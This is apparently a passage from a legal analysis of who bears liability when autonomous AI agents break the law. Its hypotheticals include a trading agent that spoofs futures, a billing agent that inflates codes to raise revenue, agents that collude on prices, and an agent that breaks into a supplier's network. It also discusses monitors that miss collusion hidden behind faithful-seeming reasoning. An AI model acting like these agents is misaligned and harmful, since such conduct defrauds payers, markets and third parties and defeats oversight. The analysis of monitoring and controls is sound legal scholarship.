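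Courts have not adopted either approach as a general rule. Gervais and Nay present *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's death after long conversations with a chatbot, as a proof of concept. The judge allowed several claims to continue, but the law firm Jones Walker notes that the order concerned matters such as product design and foreseeability and did not adopt a general doctrine of artificial intentionality.

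### The trading firm under the four theories

Suppose the firm's agent begins spoofing oil futures on its first day. Nobody reads the order records for six months. Then a manager reads them, understands the pattern and leaves the agent running. The table shows how a court would likely decide, under each theory, whether the firm intended to cancel the orders.

| Theory | First day | After six months, with the records unread | After the manager understands |
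|---|---|---|---|
| *Quoine* | No, because nobody programmed the tactic or knew of it | No, unless someone deliberately avoided finding out | Yes |
| Bant | Probably not, because the firm could show a mistake | Probably yes, because the firm kept using the system unchanged | Yes |
| Diamantis | Yes, if the agent's choice of tactic counts as an intention | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
| Gervais and Nay | Possibly in a civil case, but not in a prosecution | More likely in a civil case. A prosecutor would still need a person who consciously took the risk | Yes |

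All four theories give the same answer once the manager understands, and none needs a special theory of AI to reach it. They differ most on the first day. Diamantis's approach could make the firm liable even if it had tested the agent thoroughly and found nothing. That would be close to strict liability, although the offence would still formally require intent. *Quoine* has the opposite problem, because it would let the firm keep six months of profits as long as its staff sincerely did not know.

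Of the four theories, only Bant's depends mainly on the passage of time. That gives the firm a reason to read its records, which a rule based only on actual knowledge does not. The theory's main drawback is that the firm would be labelled a deliberate deceiver for what may have been carelessness. A civil penalty for failing to supervise the agent would give the firm much the same incentive without that label.

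A US court hearing the spoofing case would not have to follow any of these theories. *Quoine* concerns contractual mistake under Singapore law, *Productivity Partners* concerns an Australian consumer statute, and the other two are academic proposals. So under existing US law, the second premise largely holds where a rule requires intent, although the firm is still bound by its agent's trades.

Even if a court attributed the agent's aims to the firm, that alone would not make the firm's managers liable. In the Australian case, the regulator also pursued Mr Wills, the college's acting chief executive for part of the period. As Hearsay reports, he was liable because he had taken part in the conduct and knew the essential facts himself.

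## Choosing not to look, and laws that bar the defence that the AI acted alone

Mr Wills knew the essential facts about the college's enrolments. A manager whose AI agent has broken the law will usually deny knowing the essential facts about the agent's conduct and rely on the third premise of the deployer's argument, that no person at the deployer had the required state of mind. That premise will often be true, but courts sometimes treat people as knowing a fact they deliberately avoided learning, and many civil statutes accept recklessness in place of knowledge.

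### The copied deep fryer

The leading American case on wilful blindness concerns a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool, on which SEB, a French company, held a US patent. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one of the fryers in Hong Kong, and products made for foreign markets don't usually carry US patent markings. It copied everything except the fryer's appearance and sold the copies to an American firm, Sunbeam. After copying the design, Pentalpha hired a lawyer to check whether it infringed any patents, but did not mention that it was a copy, and the lawyer missed SEB's patent.

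SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam to infringe. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), the justices held that this claim requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe a patent. SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before SEB sued Sunbeam. The Court upheld the verdict anyway, because a jury could find that Pentalpha had been wilfully blind. That requires two things:

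- The defendant believed there was a high probability that the fact existed.
- The defendant took deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The justices rejected that test because a known risk need not be highly probable, and because a person can be indifferent without trying to stay ignorant. Disregarding a known risk is only recklessness, and negligence does not even require knowing of the risk.

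Pentalpha's president held many US patents himself and knew about the missing markings. The Court could not "fathom what motive" he had for withholding information from the lawyer, other than to be able to deny knowledge later, so it treated his silence as a deliberate action. By the same reasoning, a deployer that hires an auditor but hides the agent's suspicious results may be wilfully blind despite the audit.

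Justice Kennedy dissented, writing that "[w]illful blindness is not knowledge". A person may think a fact highly probable and still conclude it is false. The *Model Penal Code* allows for this by excusing anyone who actually believes the fact does not exist, but the Court's two-part test has no such exception. Kennedy also thought the doctrine unnecessary, since a jury can infer actual knowledge from someone's efforts to avoid the evidence. The two approaches would often give the same result. If the trading firm's compliance officer cancelled a review because it would confirm the spoofing, a jury might well conclude that the officer already knew.

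### What the defendant really believed

The False Claims Act, a federal civil statute, makes anyone who "knowingly" submits a false claim for government money liable for three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The Act defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as well as actual knowledge.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023) concerned two pharmacy companies that had to report their "usual and customary" prices when they billed government health programmes. According to the claimants, one company, Safeway, charged $10 for 94% of its cash sales of a 90-day supply of a cholesterol drug but reported prices as high as $108. Both companies had received a notice that "usual and customary" meant the discounted price. An appeals court thought the companies' beliefs were irrelevant because an honest pharmacy could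 have read the phrase as meaning the full retail price.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the test was what the companies believed when they submitted the claims, not what somebody else might have believed or what their lawyers worked out later. The justices did not decide whether the companies had believed their claims were false.

Four days after the ruling, federal lawyers cited it against the health insurer Cigna, which had argued that the relevant billing rules were ambiguous. The United States' *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2023) in that case includes the full opinion, in which Justice Thomas imagines a road sign that tells drivers to keep to "reasonable speeds". A police officer has told one driver that anything over 50 mph is unreasonable. If the officer later stops that driver for speeding, it won't help the driver to argue that someone else might have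 thought the sign allowed 80.

Lawyers can often construct an innocent explanation for an opaque agent's output after the event. Under *SuperValu*, that explanation helps only if people at the deployer believed it at the time. The ruling also protects a deployer that made an honest mistake.

Thomas's definition of deliberate ignorance looks broader than the test in *Global-Tech*. His definition covers people who are aware of a "substantial risk" that a statement is false and intentionally avoid checking, whereas *Global-Tech* requires belief in a high probability. But Thomas cites *Global-Tech* for the definition without mentioning any difference, so lower courts may not treat his wording as a lower standard.

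### A hospital's billing agent

Peterson and Nolette, in their Mondaq article, imagine a struggling hospital that uses an AI agent to assign billing codes to its treatments and bill the federal government. The hospital tells the agent to maximise receipts and obey the law. After several months, the agent works out that the hospital needs more money to survive, and starts assigning codes that pay more than the treatments justify. Health care fraud carries up to ten years in prison, but only for someone who acts "knowingly and willfully".

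Peterson and Nolette conclude that no human at the hospital did so, and that the staff were at worst negligent. The executives are not guilty simply because of their positions, since due process generally requires "some form of personal blameworthiness". Without a guilty employee, the hospital is hard to convict too.

That is right if nobody noticed anything. But suppose the hospital treats 5,000 emergency patients a month, and the share billed under the most expensive code rises from 10% to 30%, or 1,000 more patients a month. If each of their bills is $150 too high, the agent brings in an extra $150,000 a month. Somebody would probably notice, and the outcome would then depend on what that person thought and did. Each row of the table adds one fact to the original example.

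| Added fact | Neither knowledge nor recklessness | Recklessness | Knowledge or wilful blindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor sends a warning | Nobody reads it, or it mentions only that the agent can make mistakes | The billing manager reads that the agent inflated codes at similar hospitals, and changes nothing | The warning identifies false bills from this hospital, and the manager lets the agent send more like them |
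| Revenue rises without explanation | The manager honestly believes that the agent is finding charges that staff used to miss | The manager sees a serious risk that the codes are inflated, and keeps sending the bills | The manager compares bills with patients' files, sees that the codes are wrong and keeps sending them |
| The hospital disables the agent's logs | It did so at installation, to save on storage | The manager disables them to save money, despite already seeing a serious risk of inflated codes | The manager is nearly sure that the codes are false, and disables the logs to avoid finding out |
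| The hospital declines an audit because of its cost | Nobody suspects anything | The manager sees a serious risk of inflated codes, and makes no cheaper check | The manager is nearly sure that the codes are false, and the cost is a pretext |

The conduct in the recklessness column would violate the False Claims Act but would not be criminal health care fraud. If it went on for six months, the government would lose $900,000 and the hospital would owe $2.7 million plus penalties. The conduct in the last column could also support a prosecution, because a billing manager who knows the codes are false can hardly claim not to know that overcharging the government is illegal.

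A rise in revenue is only evidence of what the manager believed. Hospitals buy billing agents partly to find charges that staff miss, so an honest manager would expect some increase. The innocent explanation becomes harder to believe if patients are no sicker and doctors are ordering no more tests. An email from the manager asking colleagues not to look into the increase would be worse for the hospital than the increase.

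Wilful blindness requires a deployer to have suspected a fact before it chose not to look. A hospital that never kept logs was not avoiding a fact it already thought highly probable. A deployer that never looks may never form the required suspicion, which gives it a reason not to monitor.

The declined audit is the hardest case. In *Global-Tech*, the Court inferred deliberate avoidance because it could see no other motive, but a struggling hospital has an obvious one, which is to save money. Still, a clerk could compare twenty bills with the patients' files in an afternoon, so the price of a full audit would not explain why a manager who suspected fraud did not order even that. The result could also depend on which court hears the case. One appeals court's definition, quoted in a *Global-Tech* footnote, covers a defendant who had notice that crime was "particularly likely" and "intentionally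 failed to investigate". That definition would cover more declined audits than a test requiring active steps to stay ignorant.

In *SuperValu*, the justices declined to say whether a defendant can violate the False Claims Act by missing a risk so obvious that it should have known of it. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) observes that nobody knows whether the government can win on that basis alone. If it can, a hospital whose managers overlooked an obvious pattern in their own revenue reports could be liable even if they never suspected anything.

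### Is it enough to know that agents misbehave?

Most deployers have read that AI agents sometimes break rules to reach a goal. The objection is that if having read this were enough for recklessness, every deployer would be guilty as soon as its agent did something unlawful.

Just Security's guide to criminal liability takes a similar view of developers, suggesting that prosecutors would probably have to show "not just abstract awareness but a pattern of ignoring concrete, actionable risks". The guide also describes the failed prosecution of FedEx for shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies. Drug enforcement officials, the Food and Drug Administration and Congress had allegedly warned the company about such pharmacies. But the judge wanted to hear from two drug enforcement agents who had dealt with FedEx regularly and had never told it to stop shipping for any of these pharmacies. Prosecutors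 dropped the case four days into the trial. The comparison with an AI deployer is imperfect, because FedEx was accused of helping other people commit crimes, which requires an intent to help, whereas the hospital sends its own bills.

The objection is convincing for knowledge and wilful blindness, for much the same reason that a construction company does not intend the injuries its projects are bound to cause. If the hospital sends 20,000 bills a month and its agent gets one in 500 wrong, about 40 will be wrong, but any particular bill has only a 0.2% chance of being wrong. This changes if the manager learns that nearly all the agent's errors favour the hospital. Ordinary errors should go in both directions, so a one-sided pattern suggests that the agent is inflating the bills to raise revenue.

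The objection goes too far for recklessness, because the risk must be unjustifiable as well as known. General awareness can therefore contribute to liability without making everyone who has it liable. A hospital that knows billing agents sometimes inflate codes, and therefore checks fifty bills a week against patients' files, has a good argument that it was not reckless, even if some false bills get through. It would be much closer to recklessness if it knew the same thing but gave its agent a revenue target and checked nothing.

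### California's AB 316

A deployer might also argue that the agent, not the deployer, caused the harm. California has barred this defence since 1 January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not offer the defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". AB 316, the bill that created the section, drew no opposing votes in the final round, according to CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025).

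Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains that those three verbs cover the whole supply chain, from the developer of the original model to the business that deploys it. A deployer cannot argue that the AI acted alone, even if it knew little about how its vendor's model worked. The statute applies to any kind of civil claim and to a very wide range of systems, including search engines, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025). It does not apply to prosecutions, and a state statute cannot change the defences to a federal claim, such as one under the False Claims Act.

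Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Suppose the hospital's agent sent the same inflated bills to a private insurer in California, and the insurer sued under state law.

| The hospital's argument | Does AB 316 allow it? |
|---|---|
| The agent chose the codes by itself, so the hospital did not cause the loss | No |
| The insurer would have paid just as much if the codes had been correct | Yes, as evidence about causation |
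| No reasonable hospital would have expected this from an agent with instructions to obey the law | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The vendor knew about the fault and hid it | Yes, as evidence of someone else's fault |
| Nobody at the hospital knew that the codes were false | Yes, if the claim requires knowledge |

A claimant who alleges fraud has to prove a guilty state of mind, so a hospital that denies having one is disputing the claimant's case, whatever caused the loss. The insurer might object that this denial is just the barred defence in different words, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) supports the hospital's reading, since it states that plaintiffs must still "establish all the elements of their causes of action". AB 316 would help the insurer more in a negligence claim, where it would not have to prove knowledge but would still have to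 overcome the rule on economic loss.

Courts may have trouble separating the first argument from the third. The Assembly's final analysis suggests that the bill was meant to stop defendants from arguing that an AI system acted unforeseeably, yet the enacted text expressly preserves evidence about foreseeability. Courts should follow the text, which lets the hospital argue that nobody could have expected the agent to inflate codes, but not that the agent's independence is itself an excuse.

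AB 316 probably changes the outcome of few cases. The Assembly analysis gives the example of a company that skips safety tests on navigation software for self-driving cars. At a closed road, the software accelerates and the car hits a pedestrian. AB 316 prevents the company from blaming the software's independent decision, but the analysis accepts that the pedestrian could already win under ordinary negligence law. The Senate committee knew of no defendant that had won with this argument. Air Canada tried a version of it when it called its chatbot a "separate legal entity". TechNet, an industry group, feared that the bill would create strict liability, but the Assembly committee replied that it does not change the basis for liability.

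### The Texas act

The broader *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* took effect on the same day, but its main prohibitions depend on intent. It bars anyone from deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected group. A system's unequal effect on such a group is not enough by itself to prove that intent.

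Suppose a Texas landlord tells an agent to choose tenants who will pay on time, and the agent learns to reject disabled applicants. If the landlord didn't know about this, it has not violated the Act, although other discrimination laws may still apply. In California, AB 316 would stop a landlord from arguing that the agent acted alone, but the applicants would still have to show that the landlord had broken a law.

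Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the Act's prohibitions. The attorney general must give the deployer 60 days to fix a violation before suing, and can then seek up to $200,000 for a violation that cannot be fixed. The Act protects a defendant that discovers a violation through testing, which gives deployers a reason to look. But the clause doesn't expressly require the defendant to fix what it finds, so a landlord that tested its agent, found that it discriminated and kept using it might claim the protection, although continuing to use it would be good evidence of intent.

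Federal law may become stricter than either state's. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for companies that make or use advanced models. A criminal offence would raise the same question of what the company had to know.

### Which kinds of ignorance still protect a deployer

The five grades of ignorance lead to different results in antitrust, securities and tort law. Under US antitrust law, the hotel that runs its own pricing agent is not liable without an agreement, whatever it knew, so the antitrust column below covers a hotel whose vendor pools rivals' confidential data. The securities column covers fraud under Rule 10b-5, and the last column assumes a loss that negligence law covers.

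| What the deployer knew or could have known | Antitrust | Securities fraud | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It knew of the risk but not the specific harm | Usually protected, because suspecting that a vendor pools data is not agreeing to a common scheme | Not protected if the risk was serious enough for recklessness | Not protected unless it took reasonable precautions |
| It could easily have found out | Usually protected, though a court may infer that it did know | Protected unless the danger was obvious, but the SEC can use Section 17(a)(3) instead | Not protected |
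| It could have found out only at great expense | Protected | Usually protected | Protected if a reasonable firm would not have paid |
| It could not have found out | Protected | Protected | Protected unless deploying the agent at all was careless |
| It suspected the truth and avoided confirming it | Probably treated as knowing about the data, but the claimant must still prove an agreement | Not protected | Not protected |

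The anti-spoofing provision protects the trading firm more than Rule 10b-5 does, because it requires intent to cancel the orders, and wilful blindness can substitute only for knowledge. To convict the firm whose compliance officer cancelled the review, a court would first have to treat the officer as having known about the pattern. It would then have to infer from the decision to keep trading that the firm meant to cancel the orders, which is hard to infer when the officer never saw the records.

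## Existing duties to test, monitor and constrain

Cancelling the review would be much easier to punish if a rule required the trading firm to carry out reviews. Such a rule imposes a control duty, a legal duty to test, monitor or constrain a system. A firm breaches it by lacking an adequate control. The enforcer does not have to prove that anyone knew what the system was doing, and sometimes does not have to show that the system did anything wrong. If the law requires landlords to fit smoke alarms, a landlord who fits none has broken it even if there is never a fire.

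Negligence law also looks at precautions, but only after someone suffers a loss it covers. Hall asks in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* whether anything could substitute for scienter when no person is behind a financial crime. Financial regulators have had a partial answer for years, which is to police the controls on automated trading as well as the trades.

### The Market Access Rule and Knight Capital

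The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010 for brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange. The rule requires them to have controls reasonably designed to reject erroneous orders and orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and to ensure compliance with regulatory requirements (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The firm must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

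Knight Capital, a broker whose trading made up about a tenth of the US stock market, was the first firm the SEC charged under the rule. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong. Knight's order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, still contained code called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the function that told Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting the code. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused the switch for turning on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, so on 1 August the switch activated Power Peg there.

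Power Peg could no longer detect when to stop. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth billions of dollars and lost more than $460 million.

| Missing control | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| A second technician to check the installation | Nobody noticed that one server lacked the new code |
| Retesting of old code after a change | Nobody found out that Power Peg would not stop |
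| Alerts that staff had to read | The system sent 97 error emails before the market opened, and nobody acted on them |
| A comparison of orders leaving the router with those entering it | The router kept trading for customers whose orders were already complete |
| Capital limits that could block orders | Shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, which was not connected to the router |
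| Instructions on when to disconnect | Staff tried to repair the live system and removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made things worse |

Nobody at Knight wanted these trades or knew in advance that the router would make them. The SEC still found that the firm had violated the rule "willfully". It explained in a footnote that in this context the word means only that the person "knows what he is doing", whereas in federal criminal law it usually requires knowledge that the conduct is unlawful. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings.

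Reviewers in Knight's compliance programme listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A deployer doesn't need to understand an AI agent's model to ask what would happen if the agent malfunctioned. Knight had also made an earlier mistake in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote live prices, at a cost of nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without checking the others. A company would repeat the error if its accounts agent broke into a supplier's network and it responded by blocking only that network.

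The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so the firm had a strong reason to be careful even without the rule. A spoofing agent makes money for its deployer, so most of the incentive to prevent spoofing has to come from the penalty.

If the trading firm were a broker or dealer and its agent traded shares, leaving the order records unread for six months could itself breach the market access rule. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, lists failing to review completed trades for possible manipulation among the common shortcomings. A limit on order size might not stop decoy orders, because they can be an ordinary size. FINRA also criticises firms that rely on a vendor's controls without understanding how they work. Understanding those controls is a more realistic demand than understanding the trading model. If the firm were not a broker or dealer,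 the duty would fall on the broker that gave it access to the exchange.

### The CFTC's duty of diligent supervision

The Market Access Rule covers securities. For futures, the CFTC's Regulation 166.3 requires firms registered with the agency to supervise their business diligently. According to FIA (2024), a futures-industry association, this includes how the firms' "partners, officers, employees and agents" handle customers' accounts. A separate regulation covers swap dealers.

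Earlier training material from FIA (2019) notes that a firm can breach CFTC Regulation 166.3 even if nobody it supervises has broken any other rule. But the SEC's general failure-to-supervise charge requires an underlying violation, so it would be hard to use against the trading firm if nobody had the intent that spoofing requires. Under the CFTC's rule, violations can be evidence of poor supervision if they happened so often that a diligent system should have caught them. Six months of decoy orders would be a good example. *CFTC puts new spin on spoofing cases*, a Risk.net article, reports that the CFTC can charge a firm with failing to supervise its traders even where it cannot prove intent.

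In the largest recent case, the CFTC (2024) ordered J.P. Morgan in May 2024 to pay $200 million because billions of client orders had never reached its surveillance systems. According to the CFTC's order, some of the gaps arose because the bank had misconfigured a vendor's surveillance software. The bank was in breach for failing to monitor the orders, whether or not any of them was manipulative. Two banking regulators had already announced penalties of $250 million and $98.2 million for the same gaps, according to a CFTC statement. J.P. Morgan had also settled spoofing charges in 2020, which made its poor surveillance harder to excuse.

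The regulation refers to supervising people and legal agents, and an AI agent is neither. Scopino (2016), in *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?*, addresses this through the duty to supervise the employees who set up, monitor and maintain electronic trading systems. On that approach, the CFTC would ask whether anyone had supervised the engineers who released the agent and left it running.

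The second limit is harder to avoid, because many firms that trade only their own money do not have to register and so may owe no duty of supervision under Regulation 166.3. In 2015 the CFTC proposed registering some firms that trade by algorithm and regulating their controls directly, but in 2020 it withdrew the plan and adopted broader principles for the exchanges instead.

### Testing and stopping algorithms in the EU

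EU law regulates the algorithm's whole working life. The main statute is the 2014 directive on markets in financial instruments, known as MiFID II, and a 2017 regulation supplies the detail. An investment firm that trades by algorithm must do the following:

- Test the algorithm before using it or substantially changing it, including whether it behaves as intended and copes with stressed markets.
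- Have a person chosen by senior management approve its release, and at first limit what it can trade and how much.
- Block orders that exceed set prices, values or volumes.
- Monitor trading as it happens, with alerts within five seconds of a problem, and run automated surveillance for manipulation.
- Keep a "kill functionality" that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

The firm's compliance staff must also have at least a general understanding of how its algorithms operate, so an algorithm's opacity may put the firm in breach rather than give it a defence. It is unclear how much understanding is enough for a language model or a neural network, since nobody can fully explain how either works. A compliance officer could at least be expected to know what data the agent uses, what orders it can place and how it behaved in testing.

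The rules also cover many firms that trade only their own money, so the trading firm would find them harder to avoid than the CFTC's regulation. National regulators must be able to impose a maximum fine of at least €5 million, or of up to 10% of annual turnover.

### RealPage and the Justice Department's questions

US antitrust law has no general equivalent of these duties, but a settlement can impose similar ones on a particular firm. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024, alleging that it based these recommendations on landlords' pooled confidential data and pushed landlords to accept them.

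Glad described the November 2025 consent judgment with RealPage in the same speech that set out the department's view of intent. RealPage may use only rental data at least twelve months old and may not report rents for any area smaller than a state. It must also accept a court-appointed monitor and follow a written compliance policy that the department has approved.

The law firm WSGR, which represents a defendant in related private litigation, adds that the limits on training a model differ from those on running it. This matters because a model can learn from old data how tenants respond to prices, while current data could reveal what a landlord's rivals are charging. RealPage also may not suppress recommendations to lower the rent or induce landlords to accept its recommendations.

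If RealPage used forbidden data, the department could enforce the judgment without proving a new agreement among landlords. But the judgment binds only RealPage, and the states that sued alongside the department had not joined the settlement by January 2026. Tenants cannot enforce the judgment, though they can still bring their own antitrust claims. Similar terms would not affect the hotel with its own agent, because that agent uses only published rates.

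Since November 2024, Justice Department prosecutors assessing a company's compliance programme have also asked about AI and pricing software. They ask whether the company assessed the antitrust risk when it deployed the tool, whether compliance staff took part and what the company did to reduce the risk. A company does not break the law by answering badly, but its answers can affect how prosecutors treat it if someone there has committed an antitrust crime.

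Glad said that a company cannot claim to have a serious antitrust programme "if no one understands how its pricing technology actually works". Taken literally, that would rule out most language-model agents, but Glad's practical advice was to know which pricing tools the company uses, what data go into them and where the results go. A hotel could find out all of that from its vendor. Glad also said that answering "the model did it" would only lead to further questions.

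### Duties beyond finance and antitrust

The EU's AI Act places duties directly on deployers, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk.

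These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For a large company, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. People affected can complain to a regulator, but the Act gives them no claim for damages. The duties would not cover any of the three example deployers, because setting room rates, trading oil futures and reconciling accounts are not on the high-risk list.

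The UK's offence of failing to prevent fraud covers more kinds of business. Since September 2025, large organisations have faced an unlimited fine if an employee, legal agent or other associated person commits fraud to benefit them. Prosecutors do not have to show that senior managers knew about the fraud. An organisation has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it could not reasonably have been expected to have any. Government guidance recommends risk assessments, checks on business partners, training and regular monitoring.

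The offence may still not cover fraud by an AI agent, because it requires a *person* to have committed the fraud. In the Law Commission's example, an autonomous system gives investors false information that no employee has read. If no employee was dishonest, there is no underlying fraud for the company to have failed to prevent, even if it had no prevention procedures at all. A prosecutor would have a better case if a sales manager had learned of the false information and let it continue for the company's benefit.

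In Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, directors have oversight duties under *Caremark*, a 1996 decision of the state's Court of Chancery. Directors can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they consciously ignore the warnings it produces. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell sued after contaminated products killed three people. Delaware's supreme court let the claim proceed because the board allegedly had no system for overseeing food safety, the company's most important legal risk.

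*Caremark* is only partly a control duty, because shareholders have to prove bad faith, not just that a careful board would have done more. The trading firm's directors would be at some risk if they had never arranged to hear about compliance in automated trading, since trading is the firm's whole business. Directors of the company with the accounts agent would be safer, because overseeing bookkeeping software is less obviously a board's job. Any damages go to the company, not to the supplier whose network the agent entered.

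| Duty | Who owes it | What it demands | Cost of breach | Can victims sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Access Rule | US brokers and dealers with access to a trading venue | Limits that block orders, regular reviews and a yearly certificate | SEC penalties, such as Knight's $12 million | No |
| CFTC Regulation 166.3 | Firms registered with the CFTC | Diligent supervision | CFTC penalties, such as J.P. Morgan's $200 million | Not generally in court, though customers can seek compensation through a CFTC procedure |
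| EU algorithmic trading rules | Investment firms and many firms trading their own money | Testing, live monitoring, order limits and a way to stop | Fines of up to at least €5 million, or up to 10% of turnover | Depends on national law |
| RealPage judgment | RealPage | Limits on data and outputs, a monitor and a compliance policy | Court sanctions | No, but they can bring antitrust claims |
| EU AI Act | Deployers of high-risk systems | Human oversight, monitoring, logs and suspension | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | No |
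| UK failure to prevent fraud | Large organisations | Reasonable procedures against fraud | Unlimited fine | No, though a court can order compensation after a conviction |
| *Caremark* | Directors and officers of Delaware companies | A good-faith effort to oversee serious risks | Damages paid to the company | No, only shareholders on the company's behalf |

### Testing, monitoring and hard limits

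Testing before use can prevent the first harm, but it often misses rare misbehaviour. An agent that misbehaves in one task out of 10,000 would pass a test of 1,000 tasks about nine times in ten. The firm would need to test about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. A test also covers only the agent and setting the firm tried. The hotel cannot test its agent against every rival's, and a vendor's update may make last month's results irrelevant. *The Agentic Regulator* argues that validating a model once is inadequate for agents whose behaviour changes, and that periodic reviews are too slow. It proposes continuous checks alongside each model and across each firm, with regulators and independent auditors running their own checks.

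Monitoring can detect what a test missed, but only after the agent has acted. Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up when the market opened, yet the router ran for about 45 minutes, costing the firm an average of about $10 million a minute. Monitoring is more useful for the trading firm than for the accounts agent. Spoofing does its harm through repetition, so a daily review could end the scheme long before six months had passed, whereas a single break-in may do all the damage.

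Hard limits on what an agent can do require the least understanding of it. A company that blocks its accounts agent from outside networks does not have to predict which weakness the agent might exploit. But a limit can also remove the reason for having the agent. In Byrd's simulations, the agent that could not cancel orders never spoofed, and it earned far less than the one that could. Much of the difference came from spoofing, but an honest market maker also has to cancel orders and could not work under that limit.

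US brokerage regulators have begun to recommend such limits for AI agents. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* warns that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that ordinary supervision assumes. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions, where to involve a human and how to restrict what agents can do. According to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, FINRA's latest annual report goes further, suggesting safeguards including detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts.

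The last suggestion would rule out the trading agent altogether. It is not binding, but a firm that ignored it without a good reason might find it harder to show that its supervision was reasonable. The SEC's position is less clear. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats on a House committee have asked the agency to explain its view of AI agents that provide brokerage and investment advice.

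A limit may also fail, as OpenAI's closed research environment did. A firm with a hard limit therefore still needs to monitor whether the limit is working, and needs someone with the authority to stop the agent if it is not.

### When reading the agent's reasoning is not enough

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it is one way to monitor them. Lee and Park (2026) found in *Faithful yet Collusive* that this was not enough to detect collusion. They compared what nine models wrote with the prices those models set in simulated markets of two or three sellers, and concluded that overseers still have to audit the prices.

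This affects what counts as reasonable monitoring. A firm that relied only on its agent's written reasoning in 2024 might have had a good excuse, but a firm that does so now should be able to explain why it doesn't also check results. Checking is fairly easy for the trading firm, which only has to read its own order records. It is harder for the hotel, which would need an audit like the one Hartline and colleagues propose, and no existing US duty requires the hotel to carry one out.

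Firms should still keep and read their agents' reasoning. If an agent writes that it is avoiding a price war or that its conduct is unethical, the deployer would be careless to ignore the warning. Innocent-sounding reasoning deserves less weight, particularly when the firm could have checked it against the agent's actions.

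## Should duties of control replace proof of knowledge?

Legislators could extend control duties to deployers that existing duties do not cover, such as the hotel and the company with the accounts agent. Regulators and victims could then point to a missing control instead of proving what anyone at the firm knew. The case for this rests on three claims: knowledge rules reward deployers for staying ignorant, deployers can usually reduce the risk at the lowest cost, and a firm that uses an AI in place of a person should not owe others less than before.

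### What ignorance is worth

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of adopting an unlawful strategy that would earn its deployer $4 million and cost other people $10 million. An audit costs $0.2 million. If the agent has adopted the strategy, the audit has an 80% chance of finding and stopping it before it does harm. Victims can always trace the harm to the deployer, and a liable deployer pays the full $10 million.

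Under a rule that requires knowledge, a deployer that skips the audit keeps whatever the strategy earns, because nobody there knows about it. A 10% chance of $4 million is worth $0.4 million. A deployer that buys the audit has to stop any strategy it finds, since it would then know and would owe $10 million. Its chance of earning the $4 million falls to 2%, which is worth $0.08 million, and after paying for the audit it expects to lose $0.12 million. The deployer is therefore $0.52 million better off, on average, if it skips the audit, although the audit would spare other people an expected $0.8 million.

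The table compares this rule with two others. Under an audit duty, the deployer pays for the harm only if it skipped the audit, while under strict liability it pays whether or not it audited. The last column is for a weaker audit that costs the same but finds the strategy only 20% of the time.

| Rule | No audit | Audit that finds 80% | Audit that finds 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | +$0.4m | –$0.12m | +$0.12m |
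| Audit duty | –$0.6m | –$0.12m | +$0.12m |
| Strict liability | –$0.6m | –$0.32m | –$0.68m |

If the better audit is available, both the audit duty and strict liability make it worth buying. If only the weaker audit is available, the duty still leads the deployer to buy it, but other people bear $0.8 million of expected harm without compensation. Under strict liability, the deployer skips the weaker audit and pays for any harm that occurs. That is arguably better, because the weaker audit costs $0.2 million and prevents only $0.2 million of expected harm.

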